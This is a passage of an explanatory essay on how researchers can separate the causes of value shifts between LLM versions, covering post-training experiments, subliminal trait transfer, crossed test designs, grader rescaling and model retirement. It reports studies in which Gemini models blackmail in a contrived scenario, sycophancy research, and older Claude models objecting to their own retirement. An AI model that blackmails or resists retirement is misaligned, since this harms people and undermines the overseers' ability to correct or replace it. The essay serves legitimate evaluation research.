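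Their conclusion that PPO preserves earlier values is also too general. For the Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca, they report that PPO raised opposition on all 11 topics when opposing answers were preferred, by between 0.16 and 0.54, and by more than DPO did on eight of them. The paper gives exactly the same changes for the Qwen model fine-tuned on Alpaca, so at least one set must be wrong. If the Llama figures are correct, PPO's effect depends heavily on the earlier fine-tuning.

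### What later training can undo

A developer who dislikes an inherited leaning may try to train it away. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how well this works, using American survey questions on which two groups' majorities disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans. They trained models on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and measured

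agreement = answers matching group 1 ÷ answers matching either group

If 70% of the training examples match group 1, a model that reproduced the mixture would score 0.7. When the models answered directly, all the training methods exaggerated the majority, pushing the score above 0.7. Their scores stayed close to the mixture when they reasoned first. The models also moved toward the majority on questions the training hadn't covered, but less. A modest change in the balance of examples between two versions could therefore produce a larger change in their scores.

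Liu, Xu and colleagues then took 11 models with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99 and tried to bring the scores back to 0.5. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced examples worked for every model. DPO on balanced examples left the models close to where they had started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach balance. Some training sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers, could not restore balance with any mixture of examples.

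The score alone also doesn't show how firmly a model holds its position. The next table covers models that all ended up favouring Democratic answers after two stages. It gives the share of those answers that switched to the Republican one when the team applied pressure:

| Leaning after the first stage | An instruction to pick the Republican answer | Partly reversing the last stage's weight changes |
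|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

Models that had switched sides were hard to shift with a prompt but easy to shift by changing their weights. Two versions with the same value score could therefore respond very differently to the same further training.

### Why these experiments isolate a generation effect

Experiments on individual training stages come close to measuring a pure generation effect, because the researchers keep the pretrained weights, the questions and the grader the same and change one stage. Released versions usually differ in several stages, and often in pretraining text too.

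Bhatia and colleagues' comparison of PPO, DPO and SimPO is especially well controlled because all three methods used the same preference examples and started from the same fine-tuned model. But PPO's results differed between models fine-tuned on WildChat and on Alpaca, which suggests that even a well-controlled estimate applies only to the starting model.

Comparing a base model with its finished version shows the combined effect of all post-training. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for BLOOM-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that instruction tuning shifted each model's average position on Schwartz's values and made its answers less varied. The more consistent answers were not necessarily more human, because the direction of the shift depended on the model family. Tuning moved Qwen models almost straight toward the average of the human survey respondents, but moved early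 Llama models in a rather different direction. Llama 3.1's shift was closer to Qwen's.

Some of this difference may come from the measurement. Base models have not learned to answer questionnaires, so instruction tuning could make their answers more consistent just by teaching them the format. Liu, Xu and colleagues always began with supervised fine-tuning because a model had to learn to reply with an option number before they could score it.

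Developers can run such comparisons on their largest models. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the production models on moral dilemmas, unsafe requests, cheating on programming tasks and 50,000 real user prompts. The results were very similar, so the later training stages seem to have added little on these measures. The tests concern safety more than political or moral opinions, and the company does not extend the finding to other model families.

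### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise the original finding by Cloud and colleagues that a teacher that prefers a particular animal can pass this preference to a student through data such as number sequences, even when the researchers have removed every reference to the animal. Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between models with independent starting weights. According to their theory, if both models began with the same weights, learning to imitate the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction.

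Tang and colleagues tested how much the two models need to have in common. They trained students on a biased teacher's numbers and checked how likely each student was to name the teacher's animal. The second column gives the share of students that did so more than every control student, and the third gives the median increase among those students:

| Teacher and student (Pythia models, except in the last row) | Above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
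|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary for transfer, but it makes transfer far stronger when the training data consists of numbers. This advantage largely disappeared with another kind of distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. These probabilities contain much more information than a list of numbers, and a developer can easily obtain them from its own earlier models.

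Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights. They found that transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student trained with Qwen's default prompt named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time under that prompt, but 12.9% without a system prompt. The untrained model did so 8.9% of the time. An inherited trait could therefore appear or disappear when the tester changes the prompt, and be mistaken for a prompt-era effect.

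Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. But the trait in most of these experiments is a favourite animal, and the effect through numbers is clearly fragile. I don't expect it to be the main way political or moral values pass between commercial models.

The evidence from ordinary task data is more relevant. Liu, Xu and colleagues had pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three collections, covering common-sense puzzles, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then fine-tuned small Llama, Qwen and OLMo students on these answers. In every combination they tried, the students of the two teachers differed on the opinion questions in the same direction as their teachers. A developer who uses an old model only to write solutions to maths problems could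 therefore pass on some of its opinions.

The amount of data also affects transfer. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the measure of transfer rose from 2.0 with 10,000 teacher-written examples to 8.5 with 60,000. Most of the increase remained when the researchers excluded the first token in each example where the teacher differed from the student's base model.

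### Replacing the teacher's answers

To measure the effect of a written specification, a developer would have to change the rules, keep the base model and the rest of the training the same, and give both versions the same test. There is little public evidence of this kind. GPT-5's responses to users with signs of delusion improved in October 2025 after OpenAI had announced new training, but outsiders couldn't rule out other changes. Google DeepMind has published a more controlled experiment, which varied the training answers instead of the rules.

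Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines three "hereditary traits" of Gemini: expressing distress when repeatedly told it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and blackmailing someone in a contrived scenario. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another developer's model, Olmo. They used the same prompts each time but varied the source of the answers.

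When the new model was trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, it still doubted the date and blackmailed. When it was trained on answers from Olmo's own training data or from two Chinese models, both traits largely disappeared. The pretraining text was the same in every run, so most of the difference came from the teacher. Doubting that it is 2026 could be mistaken for a training-date effect because the pretraining text comes from earlier years.

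About 7% of the prompts had an answer from Gemini that mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect on the confusion about the date, but replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed it. The same was true of blackmail and the 5% of prompts that involved role-play. A developer can therefore delete every visible example of a trait and still pass it on.

The researchers counted these results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights. Tang and colleagues later found transfer between models with different starting weights, which weakens that argument. Even so, milder signs of the same behaviour in the remaining answers are a more likely explanation than subliminal learning.

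Inheritance can also make a single decision look like a trend. Suppose a model scores −4 on the economic axis of the Political Compass, and the developer adopts new rules that would by themselves produce a score of 0. If half of each new version's training answers come from the version before it, and each source affects the score in proportion to its share, successive versions score −4, −2, −1 and −0.5. An outside tester would see three moves to the right and might look for three causes. Real effects may not be proportional. In Google DeepMind's experiment, confusion about the date rose smoothly with the share of training answers that came from Gemini, but relatively few of those answers were enough to produce blackmail.

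### Pretraining or developers' choices?

The post-training experiments support the view that developers' choices matter most. Training the same base model on different examples moved it to opposite political positions, and training on different answers removed two of Gemini's traits. Inheritance or a stable specification might also explain why GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1 have such similar value profiles despite being two years apart.

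By contrast, *Alignment Pretraining* found that differences in pretraining text still affected behaviour after identical post-training. Google DeepMind's results for its third trait, distress, also suggest that the base model's influence can persist. Gemini's base model expressed more distress than Olmo's after both had trained on the same Olmo examples, and changing the teacher made little difference.

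Pretraining can also influence the reward model that grades answers, since developers usually build it from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten reward models to score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". In one case, the same developer had trained both kinds on the same preference data, and the top-scoring answers were still variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma.

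The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models, using identical data and settings for both families, and describe the difference as "surprisingly durable". Switching the reward model to another base could therefore push a developer's next version toward different values, even if the developer kept the same specification and human rankings. However, single-word answers are a narrow test, and the effect was medium-sized.

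Post-training seems to determine a model's position on subjects that its examples clearly address, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Pretraining matters more where the examples don't cover a subject or are ambiguous, and the preference data that Bhatia and colleagues examined contained almost nothing about values. But a large effect of post-training doesn't mean the developer intended it. The researchers who trained Llama on WildChat, for example, had not set out to make it neutral on immigration.

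## Which study designs can tell the causes apart?

The imaginary team that tested each version once, at its release, got scores of 40, 46 and 52 and could not say whether the versions or the prompts were responsible. A crossed design gives every version every set of prompts:

| | Prompt set 1 | Prompt set 2 | Prompt set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 40 | 44 | 48 |
| Version 2 | 42 | 46 | 50 |
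| Version 3 | 44 | 48 | 52 |

The original three scores are on the diagonal. Each version scores 2 points more than the one before it in every column, and each new prompt set adds 4 points in every row. The versions therefore account for 4 of the 12 points between the first score and the last, and the prompts for the other 8. The rival explanations that fitted the original scores, such as 6 points per version and none per prompt set, do not fit the full set of nine.

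The effects add up this neatly only if a new prompt set moves every version by the same amount. To check, the team can compare each score with

expected score = row average + column average − overall average

For version 3 on prompt set 1, that is 48 + 42 − 46 = 44, which matches the table. The other eight cells match too. If version 3 had scored 46 instead of 52 on prompt set 3, the change from version 2 to version 3 would be +2 on prompt sets 1 and 2 but −4 on prompt set 3. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of changing the version depends on the prompts.

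Real scores never match exactly, so the team needs repeated runs to tell an interaction from noise. Sunkavalli's study had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays, with three repeats of every combination. Differences in the models' overall severity accounted for 16.7% of the variation in scores. Disagreements about particular essays, which are an interaction, accounted for 14.3%, and differences between repeats, which are noise, accounted for 7.8%.

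### How small a shift can a test detect?

Kaplan turns the noise between runs of an unchanged model into a threshold:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error measures how much the result would vary with different questions and newly sampled answers. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance test, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. Halving the threshold takes four times as many questions.

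Detecting drift depends more on the number of questions than on the number of answers. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest and had a model paraphrase each one six ways, but calculated the error from the 30 questions because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree. With this set, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points in a model that almost always gave the aligned answer, and 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. Detecting a 5-point drift in the more variable models would take 50 to 140 questions. A better grader would hardly help, because the grader contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise.

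If our imaginary team's comparison of two versions on one prompt set has a standard error of 0.5 points, it can reliably detect a shift of 1.4 points or more, which includes the +2 version effect. But an interaction is a difference between two such differences, so its standard error is about 0.7 points and its detection threshold is just under 2 points. The team could easily miss an interaction nearly as large as the version effect.

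Kaplan reports every null result as a bound on the size of the effect. For example, a model fine-tuned on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful stayed within 3 points of a control model on self-interest when both reasoned before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned the control on correct advice because fine-tuning of any kind can change a model. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 points after training on correct advice alone.

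Readings of the same unmodified model also differed by up to 3 points between rented servers. Kaplan recommends running all the models on one server, but people who use a commercial API can't choose their server. They can instead alternate between model versions within each session and repeat the round some weeks later. A temporary oddity like the one Vasilyev found in Opus 5 would then show up as a difference between the two rounds.

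### Separating the build from the date of the data

The +2 per version still mixes the build with the date of the data, and further prompt sets cannot split it. Somebody has to train the combinations that the developer never released. On prompt set 1, the results might look like this:

| | Data to the old cutoff | Data to the new cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Old build | 40 (version 1) | 41.5 |
| New build | 40.5 | 42 (version 2) |

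Here the newer data adds 1.5 points and the new build adds 0.5. If the two effects simply add together, one extra model would be enough to separate them. The other extra model makes it possible to check whether they do.

The new build trained on old data is probably the easier of the two to make, because the developer can delete recent documents from a collection it already has. It must replace them with other old text so that the model doesn't also get less training, and catch any later text that slips through, as some did with Talkie.

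Researchers have built several families of small models that share a training recipe but differ in the cutoff date of their training data. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes 12 models with 1.3 billion parameters and yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Its developers trained each one from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, which avoids a weakness of He and colleagues' ChronoGPT family, where later models have had more training as well as newer text. Each DatedGPT model's instruction data also comes from its own year, so comparing two finished models shows the effect of changing the date of all the training data. Researchers can isolate the effect of the pretraining text by comparing the models before instruction tuning.

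*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) uses larger models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and trains them on web text in chronological order, so its later models have presumably also had more training. Its post-training is better suited to a study of values because it should change the attitudes a model learned from its period less than modern chat data would. About half of the examples are coding and mathematics problems and half are exercises in following instructions, and the developers screened out references to later events. Ranke-4B, a model family listed in *Wieszcz-XIX*, offers a much bigger contrast, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

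The opposite experiment keeps the training data fixed and changes the network design. For *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), researchers trained three network designs on the same web text in the same order, using six random seeds for each. A seed sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. If models with different designs differ more than models that share a design but have different seeds, the design is responsible. The researchers trained these 18 models too briefly for a values questionnaire, but the same method would work with more capable models. Commercial developers seldom train a large model twice, so a generation effect measured on one pair of versions always includes some chance variation between training runs.

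### Swapping the post-training

Crossing takes much less compute when it starts from models that already exist. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's, with three seeds for every combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which a number mentioned in a question pulls the answer toward it.

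They chose these two models because instruction tuning had changed them in opposite directions. On one measure of belief bias, OLMo's score had gone from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. After the swap, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did.

Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which may leave more of the original model in place than full fine-tuning, so their method could have overstated the effect of pretraining. But they found supporting results in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fully fine-tuned on the same two datasets. This check required no training because the crossed set of models was already online.

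*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) seems to find the opposite. Across five model families, most pretrained models rarely gave in to cues such as a user's stated opinion, and the susceptibility came largely from alignment tuning. The biases differ between the studies, but both conclusions could hold even for the same bias. In this invented example, two pretrained models start with no bias at all:

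| | Before tuning | Tuned on dataset X | Tuned on dataset Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 30 | 32 |
| Model B | 0 | 10 | 12 |

Tuning produces all of the bias, but the choice of dataset changes it by only 2 points, while the choice of pretrained model changes it by 20. Comparing a pretrained model with its finished version shows that tuning produces the bias. To explain a gap between two finished versions, a researcher needs to know how much each choice changes the bias.

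In the cross-tuning experiment, "pretraining" covers the models' design, size and text together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training date. Itzhak and colleagues considered training the same model on different collections of text, but called this "costly and unrealistic". DatedGPT shows that it is feasible for small models, where each round of pretraining took roughly 2,000 hours on one A100 chip. Nobody outside a large company can do it at the scale of Claude or GPT.

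| Suspected cause | What to compare | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, grader or settings | The same weights under the old and new test | Anyone, while the model is available |
| Post-training | The same pretrained model with the old and new post-training | Outsiders, if the developer has released the pretrained weights and the examples |
| Date of the data | The same recipe with text from two periods | Outsiders for small models, the developer for its own |
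| Size or design | Two recipes with the same text | Outsiders for small models, the developer for its own |

Outsiders can make only the first comparison on closed models. Developers could make the others on smaller versions of their models, although a smaller version may not respond to newer data the way a large model does.

### Filling gaps with anchors and a bridge

Many teams have already changed their grader or lost access to a model, so their table has gaps. *Anchor items* can repair some of them. Take the invented grader from earlier, which halves every score's distance from 40. The team has kept three answers from previous rounds and gives them to both graders:

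| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| New grader | 40 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 5 |

A new model version then scores 49 with the new grader. The simplest correction adds the 5-point difference between the averages and gives 54. Linear rescaling corrects the spread as well:

corrected score = 50 + (10 ÷ 5) × (49 − 45) = 58

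The old grader would have given 58. If the new grader had marked everything 5 points lower without changing the spread, both methods would have given 54.

Three anchors are far too few in practice. Sunkavalli tried both corrections on scores for essays that humans had already marked. On a 1,000-point scale, adding a constant cut the typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors and to 160 with 100. Linear rescaling cut it to 154, too close to 160 to be sure it was better, and a more flexible method did worse, at 178. Most of the error remained because neither simple correction changes the order in which a grader ranks the essays.

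Anchors work better for the narrower task of joining two graders' averages. When Sunkavalli used 100 anchors per grader version, the false 133-point decline described earlier disappeared on average, although any single attempt could still be off by about 13 points.

A smaller set can still detect that something has changed. Twenty essays marked by both versions were usually enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five version changes, but the smallest change, of 19 points, needed about 100. The sensitivity of Li's monitoring method also depends on how often it uses its anchors. It detected a real change of grader in 4 of 60 runs with 50 anchors and one check for every 20 answers, and in all 60 runs with 200 anchors and one check for every 5 answers.

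Old anchors may not resemble what newer models write. A *bridge period* deals with this by having both graders score the current answers for one round. With the halving grader, versions 2 and 3 might come out as follows:

| | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 46 | 52 |
| New grader | 43 | 46 |

A team that switched graders between the two versions would have recorded 46 both times and reported no change, even though both graders scored version 3 higher. The team can also check whether one rescaling formula fits the scores of individual answers from both versions. If it doesn't, the new grader is scoring one version's style differently, and the team should regrade the old answers instead of converting their scores.

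If a team has kept a model's full answers, it can score them with a new grader years later to link the old results to new ones, even if the model no longer exists. It cannot link results across a change of prompts this way, because it cannot run the new prompts on a retired model.

### When old versions are gone

If only the older version has been retired, the team can give the newer one the old prompts and compare the result with the older version's stored score. In the first table, version 2 scores 42 on prompt set 1, where version 1 scored 40. Separating the causes is harder if both versions were retired before anyone tested them on the same prompts, because the only scores are then 40 for version 1 on prompt set 1 and 46 for version 2 on prompt set 2.

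If version 3 is still available, the team can test it on both prompt sets. In the example, switching from the first set to the second raises its score by 4 points. If the team can argue that the same switch would have raised version 1's score by an amount within 1.5 points of that, the prompts account for 2.5 to 5.5 points of the 6-point rise. The change of version then accounts for the remaining 0.5 to 3.5 points, which means that it raised the score.

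Fosse and Winship apply the same reasoning to age, period and cohort, and the result depends on the assumption. With a margin of 3 points instead of 1.5, the range for the version effect would be −1 to 5, so we could no longer tell whether the effect was positive or negative. A margin based on several versions from the same lineage is easier to defend than one borrowed from another company's model, because different companies' models can respond differently to the same change. Röttger and colleagues found that one change of wording moved GPT-3.5 and Mistral in opposite directions.

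### Objections to crossing

An old model may fail a new test because it lacks the skill, not because of its values. A small model from 2023 might lose track of a long role-play, for instance. If it answers at random a quarter of the time on a scale from −10 to 10, a true score of −4 shrinks to −3 and the model looks more moderate than it is. Researchers can add questions with known answers in the same format and leave out any model version that gets them wrong. They can also give the old prompts to the new models, which usually have the skill to follow them. That can fail for a different reason, as when the GPT-4 snapshots would not pick an option on the Political Compass Test.

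A test that never changes will also leak into training data. The best protection is to keep some questions unpublished and add new ones each round, running the new ones on at least one older model version as well. Unpublished questions still reach the provider whenever someone sends them through an API, so they stay fully private only when the model is run from downloaded weights.

If the effects of version and prompts simply add together, ten versions and ten prompt sets require only 19 of the 100 possible combinations: each version on the prompts of its own time, and each version except the last on its successor's prompts. In the three-by-three example, the five tested cells score 40, 44, 46, 50 and 52, and the steps between them alternate between a change of prompts and a change of version. But such a chain provides no extra data for checking interactions, and its errors build up. Over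 nine links, the error is about three times that of a direct comparison. A few direct tests of the newest version against the oldest one available would help with both problems.

Even full crossing costs little compared with training. The test that Bhatia and colleagues used collects five answers to each of 550 questions, so nine cells would produce 24,750 answers. Li calculates that a strong grader costs $0.00156 per answer, which puts the grading at about $39. Producing the answers would cost extra, and long ones would cost more to grade.

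The most serious objection is that when the interaction is large, there may be no single version effect to find. In Kaplan's experiment, the model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful gave 1.2 points fewer aligned answers than the control with reasoning on and 30.4 points fewer with reasoning off. The plain average, 15.8 points, describes neither setting. An average weighted by use is more meaningful. If 90% of conversations had reasoning on, the weighted average would be about 4 points. But that figure would change with people's habits even if the model stayed the same, so researchers should publish the separate effects too.

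Some interactions come only from the scoring scale. A model that already gives the aligned answer 97% of the time has little room to improve, and a grader that compresses scores shrinks the gap between any two versions. Rescaling can remove some of these interactions, but a rescaling that keeps scores in order cannot remove a reversal, in which a new version scores higher than the old one on one set of prompts and lower on another.

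### Model retirement

All these designs need access to old versions, and providers withdraw them quickly. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and possibly as little as two weeks for previews. But it gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months.

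OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its standard API on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. After that, outsiders will no longer be able to use it to rerun Bosnjakovic's comparison of those two models, or to repeat Facchini's audit of the GPT-4.1 snapshot for a third September. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown through its sales team.

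OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 11 months before the planned end of API access, so the first test condition researchers lost was the one closest to ordinary use.

Graders and testing tools disappear as well. One of Sunkavalli's 12 graders, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable between the Portuguese and English parts of the study. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation tool, including users' graders, and for prompts stored on its platform. Teams that relied on either needed their own copies.

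In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called this a step beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and keeps the transcript. These interviews can't replace a values test, in which every version answers the same questions under controlled conditions.

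Anthropic says it still has to retire models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number. According to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired that model in January 2026 but kept it in the app for paying users and offers API access on request. It made no such promise for other models. Bringing retired models back for a few weeks a year would cost less than keeping them available all year, and would let researchers run new prompts on them.

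When older models are retired, researchers lose the chance to test why models' values have changed, including their attitudes to retirement itself. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that newer models object to their own retirement much less than older ones, especially older Claude models, and suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. Anthropic says that it addresses such behaviour partly by training models to view retirement more positively, which would be an ordinary generation effect. Newer training text also contains more discussion of retirement, which may also contribute. These explanations are becoming harder to test because Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 have already been retired.

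The notice period before a model is retired is the last chance to fill in its part of the table. A team can use it to run the model more than once on every current prompt set and on a pool of questions it might want later, and to save the complete answers. The team should also include at least one model with downloadable weights in every round, as Rudnicka and Juzek did with Mistral-7B, because such a model can be run on every future test.

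### What a longitudinal report should record

Common records matter as much as good designs when different teams' results have to be combined. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, gives the example of cholesterol. Researchers could not reliably link it to heart disease across populations until an American programme had given more than 500 laboratories a common reference method. For tests of models' values, a useful record would include:

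- *The model:* its exact ID, the access route, the label returned with each answer, and the release and retirement dates.
- *The data cutoff:* the provider's date and an independent estimate. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* lists January 2025 from the provider, April 2024 from the model itself, and measured boundaries at February 2023 and December 2024. The verb-tense method in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* is an alternative for models that return word probabilities.
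- *The ancestry:* whatever the developer has disclosed about the pretrained model, the post-training data and any teacher models.
- *The test:* the full prompts, system prompt, order of questions, tools, temperature, and whether and for how long the model could reason.
- *The grader:* its version, its instructions and its scores on the anchor items.
- *The noise:* the dates and number of runs, the difference between two runs of an unchanged model, and the smallest shift the test could detect.
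- *The missing answers:* refusals, neutral answers and invalid answers, counted separately.
- *The design:* which versions took which tests, and which combinations are missing.
- *The answers themselves:* the complete text, so that a later grader can score it again.
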